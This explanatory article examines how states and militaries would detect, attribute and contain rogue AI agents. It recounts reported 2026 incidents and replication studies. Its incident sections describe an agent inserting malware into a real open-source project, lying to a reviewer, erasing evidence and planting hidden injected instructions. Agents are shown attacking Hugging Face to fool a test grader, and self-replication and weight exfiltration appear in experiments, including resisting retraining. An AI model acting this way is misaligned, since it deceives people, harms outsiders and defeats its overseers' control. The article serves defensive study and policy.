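# How states and militaries would respond to a rogue AI system

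## What a rogue AI system is and who would respond to it

A rogue AI system is one that takes consequential actions no one told it to take and that the people responsible for it cannot promptly stop. Research on how governments and their armed forces would respond to one draws on cybersecurity, crisis management and international law. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) dates most of the directly relevant work to the preceding year. A government facing such a system would have to notice that something was wrong, find out whose system it was and whether a person or a foreign state had sent it, and contain it. Meanwhile, it would have to keep other governments from mistaking the attack or the response for an act of war. No government has yet had to do all of this. The evidence comes from some incidents in 2026 in which AI companies' own systems entered outside computers,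 from laboratory tests and crisis exercises, and from a good deal of argument about events that have not been observed.

### Agents and what they run on

Most people use AI models as chatbots, which only return text. An AI agent is a model with software tools that let it pursue a goal by running programs, logging in to other computers, sending messages or paying for things. Software called scaffolding, or a harness, turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back to the model. This loop can run for hours without a person approving each step. One program may also coordinate many agents at once.

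The model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, with or without its maker's consent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an "open-weight" model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone may download, takes up about 119 gigabytes. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran it on two specialised AI chips rented for 5 to 8 dollars an hour. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves, and customers send requests to these "closed" models over the internet.

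A model needs only weights and hardware to run, but an agent also needs access to other systems. It often has that access through credentials such as passwords, access keys, and the accounts that companies create for programs instead of people. Saul (2026), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, advises companies to catalogue these credentials before an incident and to work out what they can isolate without halting their own business. Cancelling a key shuts the agent out of one service but leaves the model running. Switching off the hardware stops the model on that hardware, and deleting the weights stops it permanently only if no other copy exists.

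How hard a system is to stop therefore depends mostly on where its weights and hardware are and who controls them. A system is easiest to stop when the model runs only on its developer's machines. The agent can still send commands to computers on other continents, but the developer can end the process in the data centre where it runs. If a customer's agent relies on a closed model over the internet, the developer can stop it in much the same way, by refusing its requests. Any programs the agent has left on other people's machines will still need to be removed, but they will no longer have a model to direct them.

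A rogue AI is harder to shut down once it runs on rented or hijacked machines outside the developer's control. Either the model's weights have leaked from the developer, or the agent has set up an open-weight model to continue its work. The developer can no longer switch it off, but the machines' owners can. Rented machines belong to companies with billing records, while the owners of hijacked machines may not know what is running on them. Responders have to find these owners and persuade or compel them to act, perhaps in a country with an unfriendly government.

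The worst case is one in which copies of the weights have spread widely. There is then no single point at which to contain the agent, as Air and colleagues observe, and responders must disable every copy, including dormant copies on disks, since anyone who finds one can start it again. An open-weight model is in this position from the start, without any self-copying, because many people already have the file. Its developer cannot recall it, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute notes that the developer also cannot fix weaknesses in copies that others host.

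### Control incidents and rogue systems

A rogue AI system is the extreme form of something more common, which US agencies call a control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits, stated or implied, that the operator set on the task or put in place to maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent reads and obeys it, the action counts as instructed because the criminal directed it.

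The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it shouldn't has caused a control incident without hacking anyone.

An incident can meet this definition even if it is small and an operator ends it within seconds. The term "rogue AI system" sets a higher bar, because the people responsible must also be unable to stop the system promptly. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which is stricter still: one or more systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He acknowledges that researchers have not settled on one definition.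 The word "promptly" also leaves some cases unclear, since a developer may have a working off switch but not learn for days that it should use it.

The incidents that companies and the press have disclosed in 2026 are at the easy end of the scale. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that internal OpenAI agents that had reached the internet without permission attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reports that agents with no instruction to attack anything also broke into Australian government computers. Both were control incidents with outside victims, but neither account describes a model's weights leaving its developer, or an agent setting itself up on outside hardware and continuing to run after its developer had cut it off.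 Responders have no real case of the harder kinds to learn from.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new term covers exactly the technologies that the statutory definition of AI covers, according to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. This can mislead readers of US documents, because outside government "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. An "SI control incident" need not involve a system more intelligent than a person. Usage will stay mixed for some time, since agencies need not revise older documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. In December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand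 causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI".

### What independent spread would take

To get from the easy case to the hard ones without human help, an agent would have to obtain weights and computing power, start a copy of itself and keep it running. The AI Security Institute tests for these abilities with RepliBench, a set of tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying time on a cloud provider's machines. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy on new machines and keep access to them.

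These figures are better evidence that a model cannot replicate on its own than that it can. The tests run in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible, and each covers one component of the process. A model that fails some components probably cannot replicate on its own, and the AI Security Institute designed RepliBench to support that inference. Passing every component does not show that a model could replicate in the real world, where it would have to complete the steps in sequence and unnoticed. The institute judged the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its summary of the results, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would attempt replication unprompted.

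In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the US group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told models to break into a server, copy a full set of weights and software onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%), compared with 6% for Opus 4, which is nine months older. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33% on the same measure, but it refused more than half the time, so only about 15% of all its runs produced a working copy. The small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%. In one demonstration it started on a machine in Canada and installed itself in turn on machines in the United States, Finland and India, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human action after the first prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*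 includes a comment from the team that shutting down such an agent would be a jurisdictional nightmare.

The test conditions heavily favoured the agents. The researchers built one easy flaw into each target, added no defences and gave the agents the target's address. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding real-world servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, which they did not test. The closed models also copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which they could not access. A leading closed model would have to extract its own weights from its developer or recreate them before it could copy itself, and it would then need more hardware than most hacked servers offer.

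As in an epidemic, a population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. Air and colleagues put a single replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. On those numbers, the agent has plenty of time. However, the shortage of suitable servers limits growth, and the size of the weights makes copying easier to detect, since a host that is looking can see a transfer of a hundred gigabytes followed by a burst of activity on an AI chip. Both are routine in businesses that work with AI, so they are less likely to raise suspicion there.

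An AI system could also spread without using a closed model. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a test worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) that devises a separate attack for each target and runs open-weight models on the machines it has captured. It doesn't need an AI company's service, so no AI company can cut it off. A worm that does what the criminal who released it wanted is not rogue in the sense used here, but defenders would face much the same problems.

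There is less evidence that AI agents would replicate themselves unasked than that they could. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, and that the attempts other researchers recorded generally followed a specific trigger. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents announcing that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The model was older and the setting artificial, but the result suggests that the absence of an instruction to replicate offers only limited reassurance.

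The most alarming public estimate comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage at length, including his estimate of potentially hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry about what a swarm could do by some time between March and September 2027, not a prediction that it will happen. The replication tests do not establish his timetable, because they go no further than a few undefended servers. They also predate the strongest models now in use, so they cannot rule it out.

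### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Some people object to the term "rogue" because it suggests the software has a will of its own. They say a company built it with hacking skills, gave it a goal and failed to contain it, so the company is responsible. Outside experts described the Palisade result in similar terms in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, saw a series of fairly standard intrusion steps, and Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called it "a worm with a planner attached". Watkins thinks criminals using agents are the more immediate danger. The US practices lend the objection some support, since the agencies count cases where an agent exploits a human's misconfiguration as control incidents, and tell developers to expect agents to find such mistakes frequently.

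The objection is right about responsibility and, it seems to me likely to most readers, incomplete about behaviour.

A containment failure explains how an agent got out, but not what it did next. Amodei describes the Hugging Face agents as attacking targets no one had asked them to attack and sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. One can doubt the motives this colourful language implies and still accept that an agent, unlike water, can try another route when one closes.

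Responders mainly need to know whether the system resists their efforts to stop it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once someone breaks the connections that sustain it, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system works against the response. He recommends automatic cut-offs for the accidental kind and planned, stepwise escalation for the adversarial kind. An agent may resist shutdown because of a quirk in its training, without any malice, and still require planned escalation. "Rogue" is therefore best read as a statement about control that neither implies a motive nor excuses the developer.

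### Who would respond

The first responder is the developer. While the model runs on its machines, the developer can see far more than anyone else, including the agent's instructions, its output and every command it issued, provided that someone kept the records. It can also end the process, and NIST, NSA and CISA urge developers to build the means to do so quickly and to monitor the channels through which weights could leave. A cloud provider sees accounts, payments, network traffic and the load on its chips, usually without knowing what a customer's program is for. It can suspend the account, cancel keys or isolate the machine. A civilian cyber agency such as CISA sees mainly government networks and what victims and companies report. It can warn others and help victims clean up, and CISA can issue binding orders to federal civilian agencies, but it cannot shut down a private data centre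 itself. An intelligence service watches foreign networks and governments, so it has the best chance of learning whether a state ordered the attack, and it usually passes what it learns to those who can act. A military cyber command can, with political authority, enter and disrupt machines abroad whose owners will not cooperate.

That last responder may also make rogue AI systems harder to recognise. Help Net Security, drawing on documents obtained by The Intercept, describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme that seeks agents able to copy themselves across an enemy's network with minimal human oversight, report back as little as possible and then erase themselves. It is not known whether a working tool exists. A defender who found such an agent would have trouble telling whether anyone had sent it.

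No publicly known standing arrangement yet coordinates these bodies in an AI emergency. The US government's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that task for NIST in May in *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space*, and the subtitle suggests that the work is at an early stage.

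## Recognising the event and raising the alarm

A government can respond to a control incident only after somebody has noticed and reported it. The delay is the time it takes a person to realise that something is wrong after the agent's first uninstructed action, plus the time it takes for the report to reach an official who can act. Officials can also wrongly blame AI for an ordinary breakdown, as a US cabinet secretary nearly did on national television in November 2026.

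The developer of a rogue AI agent may detect its activity through monitoring, or a victim may find traces of the agent in its logs. A cloud provider or website may notice odd behaviour by an account the agent is using, and an intelligence service may pick up the traffic while watching for foreign hackers. Whoever runs the agent can usually tell from its records that an AI system is responsible and that nobody ordered the action. Everyone else sees an intrusion that may look much like one by a human hacker.

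### The British test runs of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a detailed account of one such alarm, which involved agents it was running itself. In late July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The researchers gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. To measure the most the models could do, they also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

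According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one continuous effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The counts are also weak evidence of which model is more dangerous, because AISI has not established that it tested the two under matching conditions, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out.

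That one agent spent 34 hours trying to get malware into a real open-source program on the code-sharing site GitHub. A keyword and an email domain had led it to two software developers who had nothing to do with the test. It planned for the infected program to update itself on a machine inside the range and let the agent take control of that machine. The plan could not have worked because no such connection existed, but the agent carried it out competently, bundling the malware with a genuine bug fix and checking when its target was likely to be online.

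The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. They had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

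The hour covers only AISI's response. Detection took up to three days and depended on the agent using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, so an agent that used only ordinary connections could well have continued for longer.

People outside AISI had seen the attack without recognising that an AI was behind it. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the program's maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for its own work. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir told Reuters he did not realise he was arguing with AI agents and that their replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in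 an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request to make the change.

Demir had found malware and two dishonest strangers. If he had reported this to the police or a national cyber agency, he would have described a human criminal, and officials would have had no reason to suspect an AI. GitHub was not much better placed to recognise the agent. Its test for telling humans from software stopped the agent when it tried to register through Tor, but the agent switched to another relay and no test appeared. AISI later told GitHub that the accounts belonged to the agent, and the two organisations removed what it had left behind.

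### Incidents that nobody noticed at the time

AISI had an alarm, but Anthropic did not learn that its models had broken into three real organisations until it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The testing company Irregular had provided an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and the models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

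Better monitoring could have caught at least one of these break-ins as it happened. Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it had reached the real internet and noted that continuing would be a real attack, but it then reverted to reasoning that it was in a simulation. Models of this kind write out much of their reasoning as text, so software scanning that text for such remarks could have flagged this one during the attack.

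A few days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during tests by Irregular. A contractor's mistake can cause incidents at several developers, and none of them will see the pattern from its own incidents alone. This is one reason for a government to collect reports centrally, even of incidents that each company considers minor.

Victims sometimes detect and stop an attack themselves. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July and ended after the company's security team cut off network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the total at about four and a half days. But many potential victims lack the specialists that Hugging Face employs to look for intruders, and a volunteer who maintains a small program may have only his own suspicion to go on.

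### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, which follow an incident from preparation to public disclosure.

| Stage | Practices | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Give agents only the access they need, restrict their networks to an approved list, hold drills, set severity scores, open a channel for reports from outsiders |
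| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Securing the monitors | Watch the agent's reasoning and outputs as well as its machine and network, set "canaries" that reveal an escaped agent, keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, cancel any credentials they obtained |
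| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting | Rebuild from clean copies, replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Warn every organisation whose systems the agent used or broke into, meet legal reporting duties, share lessons |

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They want companies to record and share these too.

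The AISI case shows why several of these items are on the list. AISI had left its agents' internet access open. It also had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its tests, and it was ready to resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

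The advice to secure the monitors has some basis in what the same agent did. Developers often use one AI model to watch another, and the agencies warn them to treat whatever the monitor reads as a possible attack on it. In July, the agent posted an issue on GitHub with hidden instructions meant to make an AI coding assistant run malicious code. The assistant could read them, but a person viewing the page could not see them. An agent could plant similar text in its own output, where a monitoring model would read it.

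The guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies add that companies using such agents may apply the practices too. Ariel Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This criticism is partly fair. The agencies do tell developers to notify the organisations whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. They also ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders (National Law Review, 2026). But all of these steps depend on the developer acting first. The guidance doesn't help victims when the developer hasn't noticed the attack or doesn't disclose it, nor does it help those who see odd behaviour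 and want to know whether an AI agent might be behind it.

Companies must comply with existing reporting laws that apply to them, such as those on cybersecurity incidents, but the agencies ask them to send AI-specific details to NIST and the NSA voluntarily. So if an agent misbehaves in a way that no existing law covers, officials may hear of it only if the company chooses to tell them. Lawyers may make companies more hesitant to do so. The National Law Review article predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and it advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings confidential in court. This advice is sensible for the company, but it conflicts with the prompt exchange of transcripts that the agencies want.

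US guidance gives other countries no right to be told about an incident. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short standard record that governments and companies could exchange. It would set out the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the steps taken to contain it and any effect on outsiders. The op-ed also argues that investigators should rely on logs and the accounts of those affected rather than on the agent's own explanation of what it did. The AISI agent's denials on GitHub support this rule.

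### When an incident becomes an emergency

Even when officials hear of an incident quickly, they have no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report attributes this to disagreement among experts about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and what the best warning signs would be. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with few independent checks, and models may behave differently in a test than in use. Detection is even harder with open models, because people can run and modify them with nobody watching.

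The US practices have not closed this gap. The agencies tell each company to set its own indicators and severity scores, and list a common approach to scoring as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore grade the same event differently, and neither grade would oblige a government to act.

The threshold for raising the alarm is hard to set. One based only on damage would have missed the AISI case, in which an agent deceived real people for more than a day but investigators found no resulting harm. But if every uninstructed action counted, officials would receive a stream of alerts from laboratories that deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, which is a reason to act on early signs and accept some false alarms.

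One way to reduce the difficulty is to separate the duty to report from the decision to declare an emergency, so that reporting can have a much lower threshold. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty of this kind for the United States. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment if appropriate, examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

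Ortega models the proposal on existing rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where operators already report precursors to accidents as well as accidents. Under his definition, the developer decides in advance what would count, instead of arguing about it during a crisis. But a vaguely written case contains few claims that an event could contradict.

The 24-hour deadline runs from discovery, which limits the difference it would have made to the incidents of 2026. If AISI had been a company under this rule, its notice would have been due on 29 July, four days after the agents' first unsanctioned action. For Anthropic's three break-ins, the 24 hours would have started only when the company reviewed its old runs. Ortega's scheme also covers models already released to the public, although he notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal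 use. The break-ins and the AISI runs all took place in tests. To learn of such events, a government would have to extend the duty to testing and internal use, and it would need separate rules on monitoring to shorten the time before discovery.

### The outages of November 2026

The same uncertainty can lead officials to see an AI incident where there is none. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide for almost 24 hours. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures at every airport in the country after radar and radio signals became unreliable. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase also had failures on 16 November.

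In the FAA's case, AI was an obvious thing to ask about because three days earlier the agency had extended SMART, an AI tool that recommends changes to routes and schedules, to all 22 of its regional control centres. Thompson's *DHS Chief Says FAA Outage Shows No Sign of Attack* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on the afternoon of the shutdown that officials were looking at the tool with CISA's help. After flights resumed, Mullin said he had seen no evidence of a cyberattack or a rogue AI but would not rule anything out. The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage* gives his reasons: nobody had claimed responsibility, there was no suspicious chatter online, and investigators had found no trace of an intruder.

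A day later the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", although his engineers had not yet found the faulty equipment. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports his statement alongside a similar denial from Microsoft.

Mullin returned to the subject on Fox News on 16 November, and Hindustan Times reported the interview under the headline *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). His claim was weaker than the headline. He passed on an unnamed technology expert's theory that AI programs able to write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems, and added that this "kind of makes sense to me", as quoted in The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin's Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*. He was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack,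 not that AI was the cause. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) points out that he offered no technical evidence of a link to AI. Even if the theory had been right, the outages would not necessarily have been a control incident, because a program that overloads an old network while doing what its owner installed it to do has not exceeded its instructions.

Evidence from the network suggested a different source. The FAA found that its older equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It also noticed inconsistent data from a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. When it blocked both sites, the network became more stable. This result was much better evidence than the date of the SMART launch because it came from removing a suspected source. A contractor, L3Harris, had also been installing a new router at El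 Dorado, which was a plausible trigger.

Bedford gave the rest of the explanation on 1 December, in testimony to a House subcommittee. A technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, had difficulty again, and forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. The installation set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which then spread across the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The failure disrupted 17 of the 22 centres, and Bedford called the underlying weakness "a dormant vulnerability", according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. The day after the failure, he had listed a bad device, a bad installation and a bad configuration as possible causes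 to investigate. He testified that two of the three were the cause, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*.

Some questions remain open, though none of them concerns AI. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router maker's owner says its equipment was working as configured. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation and complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. L3Harris says FAA officials had access to them from 14 November, according to Travel Noire (2026). Investigators of an AI incident could easily face the same dispute, because the decisive records would again belong to a private company with a stake in the outcome.

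Microsoft diagnosed its own failure faster. It said early on that the cause was "not related to cyber or AI". IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the company found a defect in a July update, which did no harm until traffic rose on newer servers. About three hours into the outage, its engineers had established that the problem was a shortage of working servers and not simply a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The outage also affected Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on Microsoft's services, so a government that needed to reach an AI developer during such a failure would be unwise to depend on email.

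The published times allow a rough comparison between these breakdowns and the two incidents in July.

| Event | Start until someone noticed | Start until it was over | Start until a public explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test runs | Up to 3 days | About 3 days | 10 days | AISI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | At most 4½ days | About 4½ days | 18 days | noze |
| FAA communications failure | At most about half an hour | Under 5 hours, until flights resumed | 18 days, from a preliminary analysis | The Tribune; Thompson; Travel Noire |
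| Microsoft email outage | At most 3 hours | Just under 24 hours | About a week | El Cronista; IBTimes Australia |

The outages were obvious almost immediately because things people relied on stopped working. The agents could carry on for days because they were not trying to break anything that anyone was watching. Officials are therefore most likely to suspect AI when there is a sudden national failure, but a real control incident may not cause any visible failure until late.

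The signs that Mullin listed are also better suited to detecting human attackers. Terrorists and criminal gangs often want credit or money, so their silence is some evidence that they weren't involved, whereas an agent pursuing a technical task has no reason to announce itself. The AISI agent denied what it was doing and tried to erase the evidence. It also submitted its malware through the ordinary process by which strangers offer improvements to a program, so investigators would have found no break-in on the maintainer's systems. The absence of claims of responsibility and traces of an intrusion after the FAA failure would therefore have been weak evidence against a rogue agent. The stronger evidence was a physical fault and a botched installation, which could explain the failure without a rogue agent.

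## Tracing an attack to a model and its operator

When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an AI system had broken into its servers, it had a record of thousands of the intruder's actions but did not know whose system it was. Attributing an attack by AI agents means finding out which machines the attack came through, which model was acting, who operated the model, and whether anyone told it to attack. Answering one of these questions can leave the other three unanswered. For example, a hijacked server in Brazil might be running a Chinese model for an American criminal who had asked it to do something else.

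### The evidence and who holds it

Investigators usually begin by tracing the machines used in the attack. A victim's logs list the network addresses that connected to its systems, and an internet or cloud company can match an address to the customer using it at a given time. The address often leads only to a machine that the attacker hijacked or rented under a false name, and investigators then need logs from another company, perhaps in another country. Companies keep these logs for a limited time, and an intruder with enough access can delete or edit them. AI agents are harder to trace when they work from sandboxes, small sealed-off computing environments that may exist for only a few minutes and whose records are lost when they close.

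The developer of a closed model has the best evidence of which model acted, because it can search its record of requests and replies for the commands the victim saw. Nobody has such a record if the attacker ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, although police who seize the machine may find the weights on it. Without the record or the weights, investigators can compare the intruder's code and mistakes with those typical of known models. This evidence is weak because developers train models partly on text other models wrote, so different models share habits, and because an attacker can instruct one model to write like another.

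Investigators look for the operator through account and payment records. AI developers and cloud companies know who registered an account and from where, and banks and card companies know who paid. Criminals get around this by using stolen cards and accounts, and states do so by using front companies. When a customer buys access through a reseller, the developer may know only the reseller. Stolen keys are especially misleading, because an agent that logs in with one appears in the logs as the key's owner.

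Whether anyone ordered the attack is the hardest thing to establish. The most direct evidence is the agent's transcript: its instructions, the reasoning it wrote out, and each command with its result. The operator holds the transcript and may have good reason to withhold or alter it. An intelligence service might intercept an order between people, but it would be lucky to do so. A transcript with no order in it also doesn't quite settle the matter, because the order could have reached the agent through its training, through a web page or through another agent. (Whether a government's part in an order makes it legally responsible is a separate question, with its own tests.)

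### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI was using the test to measure its models' maximum hacking ability, with its usual filters against hacking switched off. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible by accident. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

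OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they could all install software from the same internal server. On 8 July, some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another there. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched that week, roughly 1,200 used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

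Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts a lot of test material, to look for clues about how the grader worked and how to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

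On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a weakness in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. Hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. By that afternoon they were running commands on Hugging Face's production systems, and within another half-day they had administrator-level access to parts of them. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to concern tests of this kind, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

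Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The four and a half days given earlier for the intrusion start from the first action Hugging Face recovered, on 9 July, when the agents were preparing on somebody else's machine. They spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face itself.

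### What the victim could find out alone

Hugging Face knew fairly quickly that it was dealing with AI. Its technical timeline explains that investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox. A human team could not have done so much so quickly. The machines used in the attack revealed much less about who was responsible, because the agents had relayed their traffic through the services of several parties who had nothing to do with the attack. They used a sandbox rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, an account at a storage company whose name OpenAI withholds, and ordinary public web services.

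Hugging Face publicly reported the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and had already informed the police. It said it did not know which model had powered the agents, and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. The agents ran mostly on a closed model that no customer could use, and the model's own developer had removed its restrictions.

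Safety filters on leading commercial models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation, and any government investigating such an attack should expect the same problem. Reading 17,000 logged events by hand would have taken days, so the team tried to give the work to these models. The filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the analysis then took hours. Running the model on its own machines also let the team keep the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

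The same filters blocked the inquiry at OpenAI's offices a few weeks later, and investigators could proceed only because OpenAI switched the filters off for them. A police force or cyber agency would need to agree on a similar arrangement with a developer in advance, or have a capable model of its own.

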